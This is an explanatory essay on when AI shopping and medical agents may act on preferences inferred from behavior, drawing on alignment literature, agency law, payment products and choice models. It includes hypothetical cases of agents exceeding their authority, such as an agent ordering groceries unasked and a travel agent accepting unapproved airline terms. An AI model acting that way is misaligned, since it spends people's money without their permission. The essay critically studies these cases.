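# When an AI agent may act on preferences it infers from behavior

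## What it means for an agent to act on inferred preferences

An AI agent acts on an inferred preference when it estimates what a person wants from what that person has done, then uses the estimate to act on their behalf. It might reorder groceries, book a flight, accept a price in a negotiation or cast a vote. The person is the principal, and the agent is their delegate. The agent's authority is the principal's permission for it to take a given kind of action. The agent usually has plenty of evidence about what its principal chooses but very little about what its principal has permitted, which makes it hard to tell when it may act.

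An agent can infer from a purchase log that someone buys coffee every third week, and it may be right nearly every time. But placing an order in someone's name spends their money and commits them to a purchase, and a pattern in a log does not give anyone permission to do that. A neighbor who has watched the same person shop for years knows the habit just as well, but still is not allowed to buy coffee with that person's card. People also regret some of what they buy, so an agent can accurately predict a purchase that the buyer will regret.

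Mara, an invented shopper, has an agent with six months of her grocery orders. Late on weeknights she mostly buys crisps to eat right away. On Sunday mornings she orders fruit to eat during the day that week. The shop has had the same frozen meal on offer for all six months, and she has never bought it. May the agent order for her without being asked, and if so, what?

Judging by her order log, she will probably order crisps at eleven on a Tuesday night and fruit on a Sunday. The fruit looks more planned, but that is weak evidence of what she prefers, because she may throw half of it away every Friday and the log would not show it. An agent might also guess that she would like the frozen meal if she tried it. She has not ordered it in six months, which counts against that guess unless she never scrolled far enough to see it.

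### Four things an agent might follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things a designer could align an AI system with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Four categories, divided slightly differently, are enough for an agent like Mara's: instructions, predicted choices, endorsed preferences and interests.

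Instructions are what Mara tells the agent to do. Some, like "Two bags of apples on Sunday," need little interpretation. But when she says "Get the usual," the agent has to check the log, because she usually orders different foods on Sunday morning and Tuesday night. Gabriel distinguishes the words of an instruction from the intention behind them for this sort of reason, and notes that an agent may need to understand someone's preferences just to carry out a request. Mara's agent can infer her preferences while following her instructions, because the inference serves a request she made, but the cases where she has made no request are harder.

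A predicted choice is a forecast of what Mara would do if she were placing the order herself, and it need not involve any view of what she wants. A program that had learned only that she orders crisps after ten on weeknights would do quite well. Gabriel's nearest category is revealed preference, on which "the agent does what my behaviour reveals I prefer". That adds a step from behavior to preference, which designers often take without mentioning it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products a user sees. Many papers in that field treat the task as showing people whatever they are most likely to engage with, and assume that this is also what they find most rewarding.

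Gabriel sees some advantages in revealed preferences, since the data are available and an agent can respond to them in real time without waiting for instructions. The objections seem stronger. People choose things that harm them because they lack information, are addicted, or discount the future steeply. Mara's late-night crisps may reflect steep discounting, or she may just like crisps. Some preferences are malicious or concern how other people should live, which matters much more for votes than for groceries. People also adapt their wants to what they have been able to get. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen on people who have grown used to deprivation and so ask for less. In a milder case, an agent that learned from years of tight budgets might keep buying the cheapest of everything after its principal got a raise.

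Endorsement is the principal's acceptance of a choice after considering it with relevant information and without pressure. If Mara looks over her weeknight orders on a quiet afternoon and is content with them, she endorses the crisps, whatever anyone else thinks of her diet. Gabriel's "informed preferences" are similar but hypothetical, since they are what a person would want if rational and informed. Gabriel points out that working them out means putting a corrective filter over the preferences people actually display. Whoever builds that filter decides which choices count as mistakes. Endorsement is something Mara actually does, so the agent can ask her about it. But asking takes her attention, and her answer may depend on when the agent asks. She might answer differently on Sunday morning than on Tuesday night.

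An order can also be harmful even when the person endorses it. Gabriel, drawing on Hume, observes that a person can be fully informed, reason well about how to achieve their goals, and still aim to hurt themselves or someone else.

Mara's interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. Gabriel's examples include health, nutrition, security, education, autonomy and relationships. An agent that followed her interests would be acting as a trustee, a representative who follows its own judgment of what benefits the principal rather than the principal's wishes. It would presumably order the fruit and skip the crisps. Gabriel sees advantages in this approach, because people agree more about the core of well-being than about which goals are rational, and because such an agent would not help someone come to harm. But autonomy is also one of Mara's interests, so an agent that overrules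 her for the sake of her health damages one interest to serve another. Gabriel also warns that people are not entitled to something just because it is in their interest, and an AI agent is presumably even less entitled to arrange it for them.

The four often coincide, so a designer can often manage without distinguishing them. Mara would probably choose Sunday's fruit, endorse that choice and benefit from it. The late crisps are a harder case. The forecast is that she would choose them, but her health is a reason against them, and nobody has asked her what she thinks.

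Only an instruction gives the agent permission to act. When Mara tells the agent to buy apples, she shows that she wants apples and also authorizes the purchase. A forecast, an endorsement or a benefit to her health is at most a reason to think that an order would be a good one. Even if Mara is happy with her crisps, she may still want to place the order herself. The agent's authority has to come from her, on terms that she understands and can revoke.

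Gabriel's remaining target is values, which means doing what is morally right by the standards of a person or a society. Gabriel favors it because moral principles can combine a person's own direction with fixed limits on what the agent may do. Most grocery orders fall well within those limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give preferences an even smaller role. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that the results shift with time and context, so an assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant rather than a ranking of outcomes. That may well be right about assistants in general, but it does not settle Mara's case, because a good assistant still has to decide about the crisps and would consider what she wants and what she has allowed.

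### What agents may buy at the end of 2026

So far, the largest companies have mostly kept what an agent infers separate from what it is permitted to do. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI announced a service that lets its agents pay merchants and requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). At launch it is open only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, through OpenAI's personal agents, called "dots". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once, then before each purchase reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with something like a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network then issues a substitute card number, called a token, so that neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed the agent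 to buy.

With a check like this, an agent could infer anything about Mara, because its inferences would affect only what it proposed. Her fingerprint would authorize the purchase, but it would not reliably show that she endorsed it. A tired person can approve a bag of crisps in two seconds, and the purchase will still be recorded as authorized.

Approval can also come earlier. A customer can tell Amazon's Alexa for Shopping assistant to buy a T-shirt once the price drops to $15. The software checks the price regularly and completes the order with the customer's default payment method. When Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested the same kind of purchase in Amazon's Rufus shopping bot, the shopper had to tick a box labelled "Auto Buy" and then had 24 hours to cancel. The feature was still current in late September, when *How to set up Amazon Alexa's price drop alerts and auto-buy feature*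 (Godwin, 2026) explained it. No human approves the final payment, but the shopper has already named the item and the price, so there is almost nothing left to infer. Amazon's assistant does use inference when a customer asks it to add their "frequently ordered cleaning products" to the cart, because it searches past orders to decide which products those are. In that case, the customer still checks out with a tap.

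Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI expects users to eventually let their agents handle whole purchases without approving each one, within limits they set beforehand on the amount, the kind of goods or the period. The agent would then start to choose what to buy based on its reading of the log. Suppose Mara allows "groceries, up to $40 a week". This is a mandate, a recorded statement of what the delegate may do and within what limits. Crisps, fruit and the frozen meal all fit within it, so the agent has to choose among them, and the obvious basis for that choice is her six months of orders.

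Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, supports letting agents buy things without approval for every purchase, but expects problems. Wagman, who founded an AI company, calls an agent that needs such approval "a faster checkout button, not an agent". In a hypothetical example, an agent books a family vacation on a $5,000 budget. It buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, chooses a hotel that is a 40-minute trip from the sea, and accepts new terms from the airline's agent that leave out checked bags. Every payment is within the agent's spending authority, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," Wagman writes, and even a cryptographically signed mandate cannot prove that the agent read the family's preferences correctly.

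Outsiders see even less. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Even with the principal's permission, an agent may be unable to complete a purchase. Steele reports that Amazon moved to block Meta's Muse assistant from shopping on its site and United Airlines announced restrictions on agents' access to its digital platforms.

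### Revealed preference and liquid democracy

Economists have long inferred what people want from their choices, and they call the resulting ranking a revealed preference. If Mara could have had crisps, fruit or the frozen meal and took the crisps, an observer ranks crisps above the other two. More choices add more comparisons. If the comparisons cover every pair of options and never run in a circle, the observer can give each option a number, its utility, such that Mara always takes the available option with the highest number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that results of this kind, known as representation theorems, are a large part of the method's appeal, because an observer who accepts the assumptions can infer preferences from choices without asking anyone. AI researchers use the same idea in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the reward that would explain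 the behavior it has observed.

Mara's log does not fit the scheme neatly, because she puts crisps above fruit on Tuesday and fruit above crisps on Sunday. An economist could reply that a snack for now and a lunch for Thursday are different goods. That removes the contradiction, but the agent can then learn nothing about her Tuesday choices from her Sunday ones. If the foods are the same goods on both days, she has ranked them both ways, and the agent needs some further reason to believe one ranking over the other. Behavioral welfare economics, which studies what can be inferred about a person's good from inconsistent or mistaken choices, offers several candidate reasons. An agent needs such reasons to judge whether a choice reflects what the person wants.

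Liquid democracy, by contrast, is a form of voting in which people delegate deliberately. Each person may vote directly or give their vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. If Ana gives her vote to Ben, and Ben passes both of their votes to Chloe, the three form a delegation chain. Chloe's voting weight, the number of votes she casts, is then three. Ana chose Ben because she trusted him, but she did not choose Chloe and may not know that Chloe has her vote. If many other chains also end at Chloe, her judgment, including any mistake she makes, determines how a large number of votes are cast.

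Shopping agents can end up in the same arrangement. Mara's agent might hand part of an order to a supermarket's agent, which might hand it to a courier's. Many people might also rely on the same agent. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If one in a hundred of them let its agents choose their groceries, a single company's models would be shopping for twelve million people, and one bad assumption about late-night orders could affect a large share of them.

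Ana has given Ben authority, but he may have only a vague idea of what she thinks. Mara's log contains a lot about what she picks but no grant of authority. If Mara gives her agent the $40 mandate, it will have permission to act but, like Ben, will have to guess what she thinks, and much of its evidence will be a record of what she ate on weeknights after ten.

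## Establishing what the agent has been permitted to do

Suppose Mara's agent orders a bag of crisps at eleven on a Tuesday night without any instruction from her. She was about to order the same bag herself. The agent predicted her choice correctly, but it spent her money without permission. Now suppose she has given it the $40 grocery mandate, and it buys a pineapple because she bought two in March. Those were for a party, and she dislikes pineapple. The agent guessed wrong, and Mara can complain about its judgment, but it had permission to buy groceries.

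A better model would have avoided the pineapple but not the crisps, because the forecast about the crisps was already correct. Designers confuse accuracy with permission when they let an agent buy whenever it is, say, 95% confident that the person wants the item. The threshold limits how many unwanted items arrive, but raising it doesn't mean the person has agreed to the purchases.

Permission is more than protection against wrong guesses, so even an agent that predicted a person's preferences perfectly would need it. Suppose someone knows exactly what a friend thinks of a planned road and signs the friend's name to a petition against it. The signature matches the friend's opinion, but it is still a forgery, even if the friend would have signed the next day, because the decision to sign was the friend's. This is harder to see with groceries, because few people would mind if the right crisps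 arrived unasked.

### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

Software can be reliable and secure and still act for people who never asked it to. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu (2026) therefore proposes judging the delegation separately from the system and sets five conditions the delegation must meet.

Authorization requires that users decide which activities they delegate and on what terms, and that they can suspend, change or withdraw permission. Bounded scope means clear limits, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted tasks, or situations where the agent must ask for permission again. Intelligible oversight means users can reconstruct what the agent did, on what authority and for what purpose, though they need not understand the model inside it. Contestability means users can interrupt, revise, refuse or reverse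 what the agent does. Delegation should also preserve practical human capacities, so that people stay involved enough to supervise and judge.

Mara's agent could meet most of these requirements with ordinary software. Mara would switch on grocery orders herself and set the $40 limit. The log would record "fruit, because you ordered it on most Sundays," and she could cancel an order until the shop packed it.

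The condition about human capacities is harder to apply. Mateescu supports it with a survey of 666 people in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking, but concedes that the survey did not study delegation. The survey also found only an association, and people who think less critically may use AI more. Mara may also be glad to forget how to order groceries. But it seems right to require, more narrowly, that she remain able to tell whether the agent is doing its job, because a cancel button is of little use to her if she no longer knows what food costs.

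Mateescu presents the list as a synthesis of concerns that recur in research on delegation and automation, and does not test whether agents that satisfy it serve people better. It works best as a checklist. By this checklist, Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which books restaurants and buys tickets in the background, does fairly well on authorization because the user starts each delegation. Mateescu leaves open the long-term effects of relying on it.

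Watching a user does not give an agent permission to act for them. Mateescu argues that acting for someone requires a transfer of discretion grounded in that person's intentions, so delegation "cannot legitimately emerge from passive system use" or from accepting a platform's general terms. A defender of inference could reply that a good model can infer those intentions. For example, if Mara has told three friends by email that she hates ordering groceries and has tried two meal-kit services, her agent might reasonably conclude that she wants someone else to order them.

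Six months of orders are good evidence that she would say yes if the agent asked, and a good reason to ask her. But she has not said yes, and treating the orders as if she had makes the rest of the condition harder to meet. She can cancel an instruction by giving another one. If the agent's authority came from her shopping pattern, she would have to shop differently to withdraw it, and she would not know that she had to. The orders also don't settle whether the agent may buy crisps at double the price or from a different shop. The agent would have to set those limits using the same model that they are supposed to restrain, so a mistake in the model could also enlarge its permission.

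### What agency law counts as permission

The law has detailed rules on how one person comes to act for another. They do not apply directly to Mara's software, because a computer program cannot be a legal agent, even when it serves as an intermediary (Kleinberger, 2011). The rules are still useful as a model, since they deal with human agents who also had to guess what their principals wanted.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) is the standard American summary of agency law. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes, based on the principal's "manifestations" to it, that the principal wants it to act that way. A manifestation is an outward sign of what the principal wants or agrees to. The neighbor who knows a shopper's coffee habit has no such sign to rely on.

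Because the test is reasonable belief, an agent can be wrong and still have authority. The agent probably had authority to buy the pineapple, because Mara asked for groceries, which include pineapple, and she had bought it before. It would not have had authority if she had told it in April that the pineapples were for guests.

Under Section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal's manifestations designate or imply, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers call the authority that the principal spelled out express and the rest implied. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a set of teaching materials, gives the example of someone hired to drive a package across the country. The driver may buy gasoline on the principal's account, because the trip requires it, but has no authority to sell a house.

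The harder examples involve terms hidden inside a permitted deal. In one hypothetical, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books, which lets Adam sign a purchase contract. The seller, Paul's enemy from school, slips in a clause that sends Paul's old bullying claims to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign that contract, because nobody would reasonably read a request for books as permission to give up a trial over something else. Open Casebook pairs this with a 2018 case in which a court held that a tax and estate planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form. Wagman's imaginary travel agent, which accepted airline terms without checked bags, is a less clear case. Booking a flight normally includes accepting the fare conditions, so the agent's authority would depend on what it had reason to know about the family's luggage.

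An agent may properly use inference to work out its implied authority. Under section 2.02, it should give the principal's words the meaning it knows the principal intends, or otherwise the meaning a reasonable person in its position would give them in context. Under that rule, the agent could check Mara's log when she says "Get the usual." In each of these examples, though, the principal has made a request for the agent to interpret.

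### Conduct and silence

According to Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a principal can confer authority through actions as well as statements, provided that these give the agent a reasonable belief about what the principal wants it to do. Mara's orders might seem to qualify, since placing an order is an action.

Under section 3.01 of the Restatement, a principal gives an agent authority by expressing to the agent that they assent to its acting on their behalf. When Mara orders crisps on a Tuesday, she tells the shop that she wants crisps, but she doesn't tell her agent anything or express a view about who should place the next order. If she dragged the crisps into a list labelled "reorder these for me," she would grant authority with a very similar movement of her finger. A designer can usually tell the two apart by asking whether the user would know that she was giving the agent an instruction.

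Silence is less clear. Suppose the agent begins buying a weekly bag of crisps without permission, and Mara says nothing for twenty weeks. The shop may have a claim against her under section 2.05, which can make people liable to someone who relied on a mistaken belief that they had authorized an agent, if they carelessly caused that belief, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. This rule protects the shop from a loss but does not give the agent permission to place the orders.

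Between Mara and the agent, it matters whether her silence reasonably conveys assent. If she opens a notification about each order, could cancel with one tap, and eats the crisps, then by the twentieth week the agent has decent grounds to think she accepts the arrangement. If the charge is a $3 line on a card statement she never reads, her silence is not evidence of assent. Even in the first case, her assent covers only a weekly bag of crisps at about $3.

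The agent was also wrong to place its early orders, because it had no authority to do so. Under section 8.09, a human agent has a duty to act only within its authority. If enough unopposed orders turned into permission, designers would have a reason to let their agents start without asking and wait. A human agent in another city in 1850 might have needed a rule like that because messages were slow, but software that can send a question to Mara's phone doesn't need one.

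An agent may infer that its permission has ended from evidence that could never have created it. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to its acting. If Mara's agent sees that she has booked two weeks abroad, it should hold the Sunday fruit, even though she has not changed the mandate. She can also revoke the authority directly, whatever she agreed to before, and under section 3.10 the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Requiring less evidence to stop suits a shopping agent, since stopping by mistake usually causes nothing worse than a late delivery.

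### A thousand approvals

Payment companies already expect repeated approval to lead to broader permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports on a partnership under which users would set spending caps, approval thresholds and limits on merchants. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, imagined a shopper approving a thousand of the agent's purchases, after which "your agent says, 'Do you want me to just not check?'"

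Each of those approvals authorized one purchase. Together they are strong evidence that the agent proposes things the shopper accepts. If the shopper refused none of the thousand proposals, we can be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below about 0.3%, because at a higher rate the chance of seeing no refusals would be less than one in twenty. But this assumes that future purchases will resemble past ones and that the shopper looked at each proposal. A thousand approvals of paper towels are weak evidence about whether the shopper would accept the agent's choice of headphones, and someone who taps "approve" from habit would produce the same record.

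The agent in Forestell's picture at least asks. A yes would be the clearest kind of manifestation, made to the agent and about the agent's own powers. But the question is weak because it doesn't specify what the agent would buy, how much it could spend or how long the arrangement would last.

The Restatement has a stricter standard for when an agent asks the principal to consent to something that would normally breach its duty of loyalty, such as taking a payment from a seller. Under section 8.06, the agent has to act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also concern a particular act, or acts of a specified type that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. That would be a sensible standard for ending routine checks too, especially if the company behind the agent earns more when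 people buy more. The agent might tell Mara that she has approved 212 grocery orders under $40 from one shop and changed nine of them, and ask whether it may place similar orders until March without checking with her.

If she agrees, the agent loses a source of correction. It learned from the nine changes, but from then on it would hear from her only when she was annoyed enough to complain. An end date gives her a chance to review the agreement.

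### When the patient cannot be asked

It is easy to require Mara's permission because she can answer a question. Requiring permission is harder in medicine. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lacked the capacity to decide when doctors needed an important decision. Ordinary agency law offers little help in such cases. Under section 3.08 of the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when it has notice that the principal has permanently lost capacity, unless the principal provided otherwise in writing, which most people have not done.

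When a patient cannot decide, a relative usually decides for them and is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper on extending the idea to children, separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided from the moral claim that this is the right decision. A more accurate prediction helps only with the factual question.

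Relatives are not very good at predicting which medical treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a 2006 review of 16 studies. Researchers asked people whether they would want treatments like resuscitation in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke. They separately asked each person's surrogate, the relative or other person who would decide for them, to predict the answer. Across 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin assigned by law.

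Even 68% may flatter them, because many of these questions have a popular answer. In one stroke scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug, and their surrogates matched them 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have beaten the families. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

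κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so random pairing would give about 95.1% agreement. Kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.18. A shopping agent that predicts milk every week could also have high agreement without doing much better than chance.

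Evidence conflicts on whether talking beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found that explicit discussion did not improve accuracy, while a 1994 study listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* linked it with a large improvement. According to research summarized in *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' own values and assumptions about life with dementia also seem to affect whether they recommend life-sustaining treatment.

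### Predicting what a patient would want

Shalowitz and colleagues tried replacing the relative with a crude rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time, and surrogates, who knew the patient well, were right 78.4% of the time. These scenarios were probably easier than the review's average.

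In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to relate treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. Funer and Hempeler explain that Rid and Wendler considered three ways to use it. Doctors and relatives could consult the prediction in their discussion, follow it unless a surrogate objected, or follow it unless they had a compelling reason to think that it contradicted the patient's values. The prediction and its accuracy would be the same in each case, but its power over the patient would be very different, so someone has to choose among these arrangements on grounds other than accuracy.

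*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor trained on the individual patient. A large language model would be further trained on the person's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers or choices in specially designed experiments. Relatives or doctors could then put questions to this "digital psychological twin". It would also estimate how sure the person was, and how the person would have wanted others to make the decision.

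Nobody has yet reported a full test of that design. The closest study is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and more conventional machine learning to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers built three models, one using demographic data, one using data likely to be in health records, and one using richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. However, the study tested only one yes-or-no question, which people answered while well.

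Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that AI simulations could be around 85% accurate, far better than most surrogates. They cite simulations of 1,052 people, built from two-hour interviews. But that 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own survey answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched about 68%. The 85% therefore can't be compared directly with the surrogates' 68%, which is a share of correct answers. The simulations also answered general survey questions, and results elsewhere are weaker. In one part of *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), similar models correctly predicted fewer than 60% of individual choices.

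### The autonomy objection

Many critics think that more accurate predictions would not solve the main problem. Funer and Hempeler argue that doctors respect a patient's autonomy more fully when they follow wishes the patient deliberately expressed than when they follow even a highly accurate prediction. One reason they give is that a person's own considered statement is usually a better guide than a correlation. They also draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives, the documents in which people set out their future care, are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient makes a decision by signing one, whereas a model's prediction of the same decision only describes the patient.

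In *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, Mainz (2022) adds that people may care how others work out their wishes. A patient might want treatment and still object to doctors inferring it from her age and religion, or from jokes she posted ten years ago.

Earp and colleagues replied in 2024 that critics hold software to a higher standard than families. If a daughter correctly reports what her father wanted, few people object that she never understood his reasons. They also proposed that people decide in advance whether to have a predictor at all and what data it may use. People who object to the method could then refuse it, and signing up would itself be an act of self-determination. That answers Mainz fairly well for people who were asked in time. For everyone else, Earp and colleagues listed several options, including going ahead without consent,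 but didn't choose among them. By 2026 they were more cautious and wanted any early use to be limited to supporting human decision-makers, with explicit consent from the patient or a proxy for each kind of data.

The disagreement depends partly on what autonomy means. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which surveyed German doctors, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. Sovereignty means that patients form and express their own decisions, which neither a predictor nor a relative helps an unconscious patient do. Authenticity means that the treatment fits the patient's preferences, so a more accurate predictor is an improvement.

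This makes the comparison with families a strong but limited reply. When the patient left no instructions, relatives are also predicting, often badly, and the software displaces no better-authorized answer. But a prediction is still not consent, and medical practice does not treat it as consent. Relatives who are right 68% of the time get to decide because the patient or the law appointed them, and a model that is right 70.6% of the time does not gain that authority by being slightly more accurate. Surrogates seem to agree. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the use of predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should control how the decision is made.

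### When the person can be asked

The case for acting on a prediction in medicine is that the patient cannot answer and someone has to decide anyway, since withholding treatment is also a decision. Mara can usually answer, and the agent usually doesn't have to decide for her, because if it does nothing, no crisps are bought. Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order of priority in medicine. A capable patient's present choice comes first, then wishes the patient expressed earlier, then presumed wishes, and finally the patient's best interests. An agent that orders from Mara's log without asking her skips to presumed wishes, even though she has her phone with her and could decide herself.

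Mara's answers would also show the agent where its guesses are wrong, whereas nobody can fully check a prediction about an unconscious patient. And if she changes her mind, she can edit her mandate. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, which is a problem for written directives as well as for predictors.

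Questions take up Mara's attention, so the agent cannot sensibly ask about every item. Earp and colleagues report a proposal from the medical debate that would help. Two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest that a predictor could fill in a draft advance directive while the person can still approve or correct it. Mara's agent could similarly use her six months of orders to draft rules for her approval, such as fruit every Sunday for up to $15 and no crisps after ten at night unless she asks. If she keeps the fruit rule and changes the crisps rule to two bags a week, the agent has permission to buy only two, even if it predicts that she would have bought three.

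## Inferring a preference from behavior

Even with permission to buy groceries, Mara's agent needs a way to infer from her order log how she ranks crisps and fruit.

In the usual method, the designer assumes a model of how people choose, for example that they take whatever they like most. Each option gets an unknown utility, and a program looks for the utilities that would have made the person's recorded choices most likely. Economists and machine-learning researchers developed this method separately and ended up with nearly the same mathematics, as Rawat and Rust show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps data to estimate how travelers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and hills. The resulting recommendations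 improved route quality by 16–24%.

A program can also copy behavior without estimating any utilities, and that may be enough for routine orders. Utilities help when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data contain little evidence about the effects of a lower tax. Economists estimated what car buyers want, then calculated how buyers would respond to tax rates the country had not tried. Mara's agent would face a small version of this problem if the shop stopped selling her crisps.

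In the strictest choice model, people always choose the option they rank highest. Economists test this with the weak axiom of revealed preference. As Kops and Tsakas state it in *Choice via AI* (2026), someone who chooses x when y is available must never choose y when x is available. If a person obeyed this rule for every possible set of options, a single ranking would explain all their choices. Mara breaks the rule every week, provided that crisps and fruit count as the same goods on Tuesday as on Sunday.

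Almost everyone breaks it sometimes, so most software assumes that people choose noisily. In the Boltzmann model, also called softmax or logit, the probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ exp(β·u(b))

where u is utility and the sum runs over every available option b. The number β measures how reliably the person takes the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always taking the best.

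Rawat and Rust derive the formula by assuming that the person always takes the best option but has reasons the observer can't see, such as a headache or a guest. If those reasons add a random amount to each utility, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, the Boltzmann formula gives exactly the chance that an option has the highest total. AI researchers more often treat the randomness as error. So if Mara occasionally orders fruit at night, an economist may think she had a reason to and an AI researcher may call it a mistake, and the formula fits both explanations equally well.

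Suppose Mara placed 100 late weeknight orders, 90 for crisps and 10 for fruit. The best fit gives crisps a 90% probability, so β times the utility gap equals the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. Her orders let us estimate only that product, not β or the gap separately. She might strongly prefer crisps to fruit but choose carelessly, or have only a slight preference and choose with more care.

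With 26 Sunday orders added, all for fruit, the totals become 90 to 36, and the product falls to about 0.9. Crisps still rank first, and the fitted model gives them a 71% chance on any Sunday, although she has never ordered them on one. The model cannot represent a weekly pattern, so it treats the Sunday fruit orders as noise.

She has never bought the frozen meal, so the program fits her behavior better each time it lowers the meal's utility, and it will keep lowering it without limit even though she may never have seen the meal. Gabriel points out that revealed preferences are reliable only for choices that people encounter.

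### Two models that fit Mara's log

A better choice model has to account for timing, which it can do in more than one way. In both models below, fruit is worth 0 and Mara makes no random errors.

In model A, eating crisps gives her 5 units of pleasure immediately and takes away 8 later, perhaps through poor sleep and worse health. When she decides, she gives delayed effects half weight. At eleven on a Tuesday night, crisps are worth 5 − 4 = 1 to her, so she orders them. On Sunday morning, both effects are in the future, so crisps are worth half of 5 − 8, or −1.5, and she orders fruit.

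In model B she enjoys crisps more at night than by day, and she doesn't discount the future this way. Crisps give her 5 at night and 2 by day, with a downside of 3 either way, so on Tuesday night they are worth 2. Her Sunday order is for daytime eating, when they are worth −1, so she picks fruit.

| Value of crisps (fruit = 0) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered Tuesday night, eaten at once | 1, orders crisps | 2, orders crisps |
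| Ordered Sunday, eaten by day | −1.5, orders fruit | −1, orders fruit |
| Eaten at night, all effects counted in full | −3, fruit ranks first | 2, crisps rank first |
| Ordered Sunday for late Tuesday delivery | −1.5, orders fruit | 2, orders crisps |

The models make the same predictions about every order she has placed, but they differ on whether crisps at night are good for her by her own long-run ranking. If A is right, an agent that orders them is helping her do something that does her more harm than good, whereas if B is right, an agent that withholds them is needlessly depriving her of a snack she likes. The models also differ on whether the late hour changes what the crisps are worth to her or is only an ancillary condition, a feature of the setting that sways her choice without changing their worth.

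Another year of similar orders wouldn't help decide between the two models. Even if Mara sometimes chose at random, a designer could adjust the numbers in either model to match any log with mostly crisps at night and mostly fruit on Sundays.

A new kind of order would help distinguish model A from model B. If the shop delivers late in the evening, the agent could ask Mara on Sunday what she would like to arrive at eleven on Tuesday night. Model A predicts that she would choose fruit, and model B predicts crisps.

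If she picked crisps, that would be strong evidence against A. Picking fruit would count against B, but less clearly, because Mara may be bad at imagining on a Sunday morning how good crisps will taste on Tuesday night. If she expected enjoyment of 2 from the crisps but would really get 5, at a cost of 3, she would order fruit on Sunday even though crisps rank first for her at night. The agent would need to ask her something else, such as how she felt about the last few bags.

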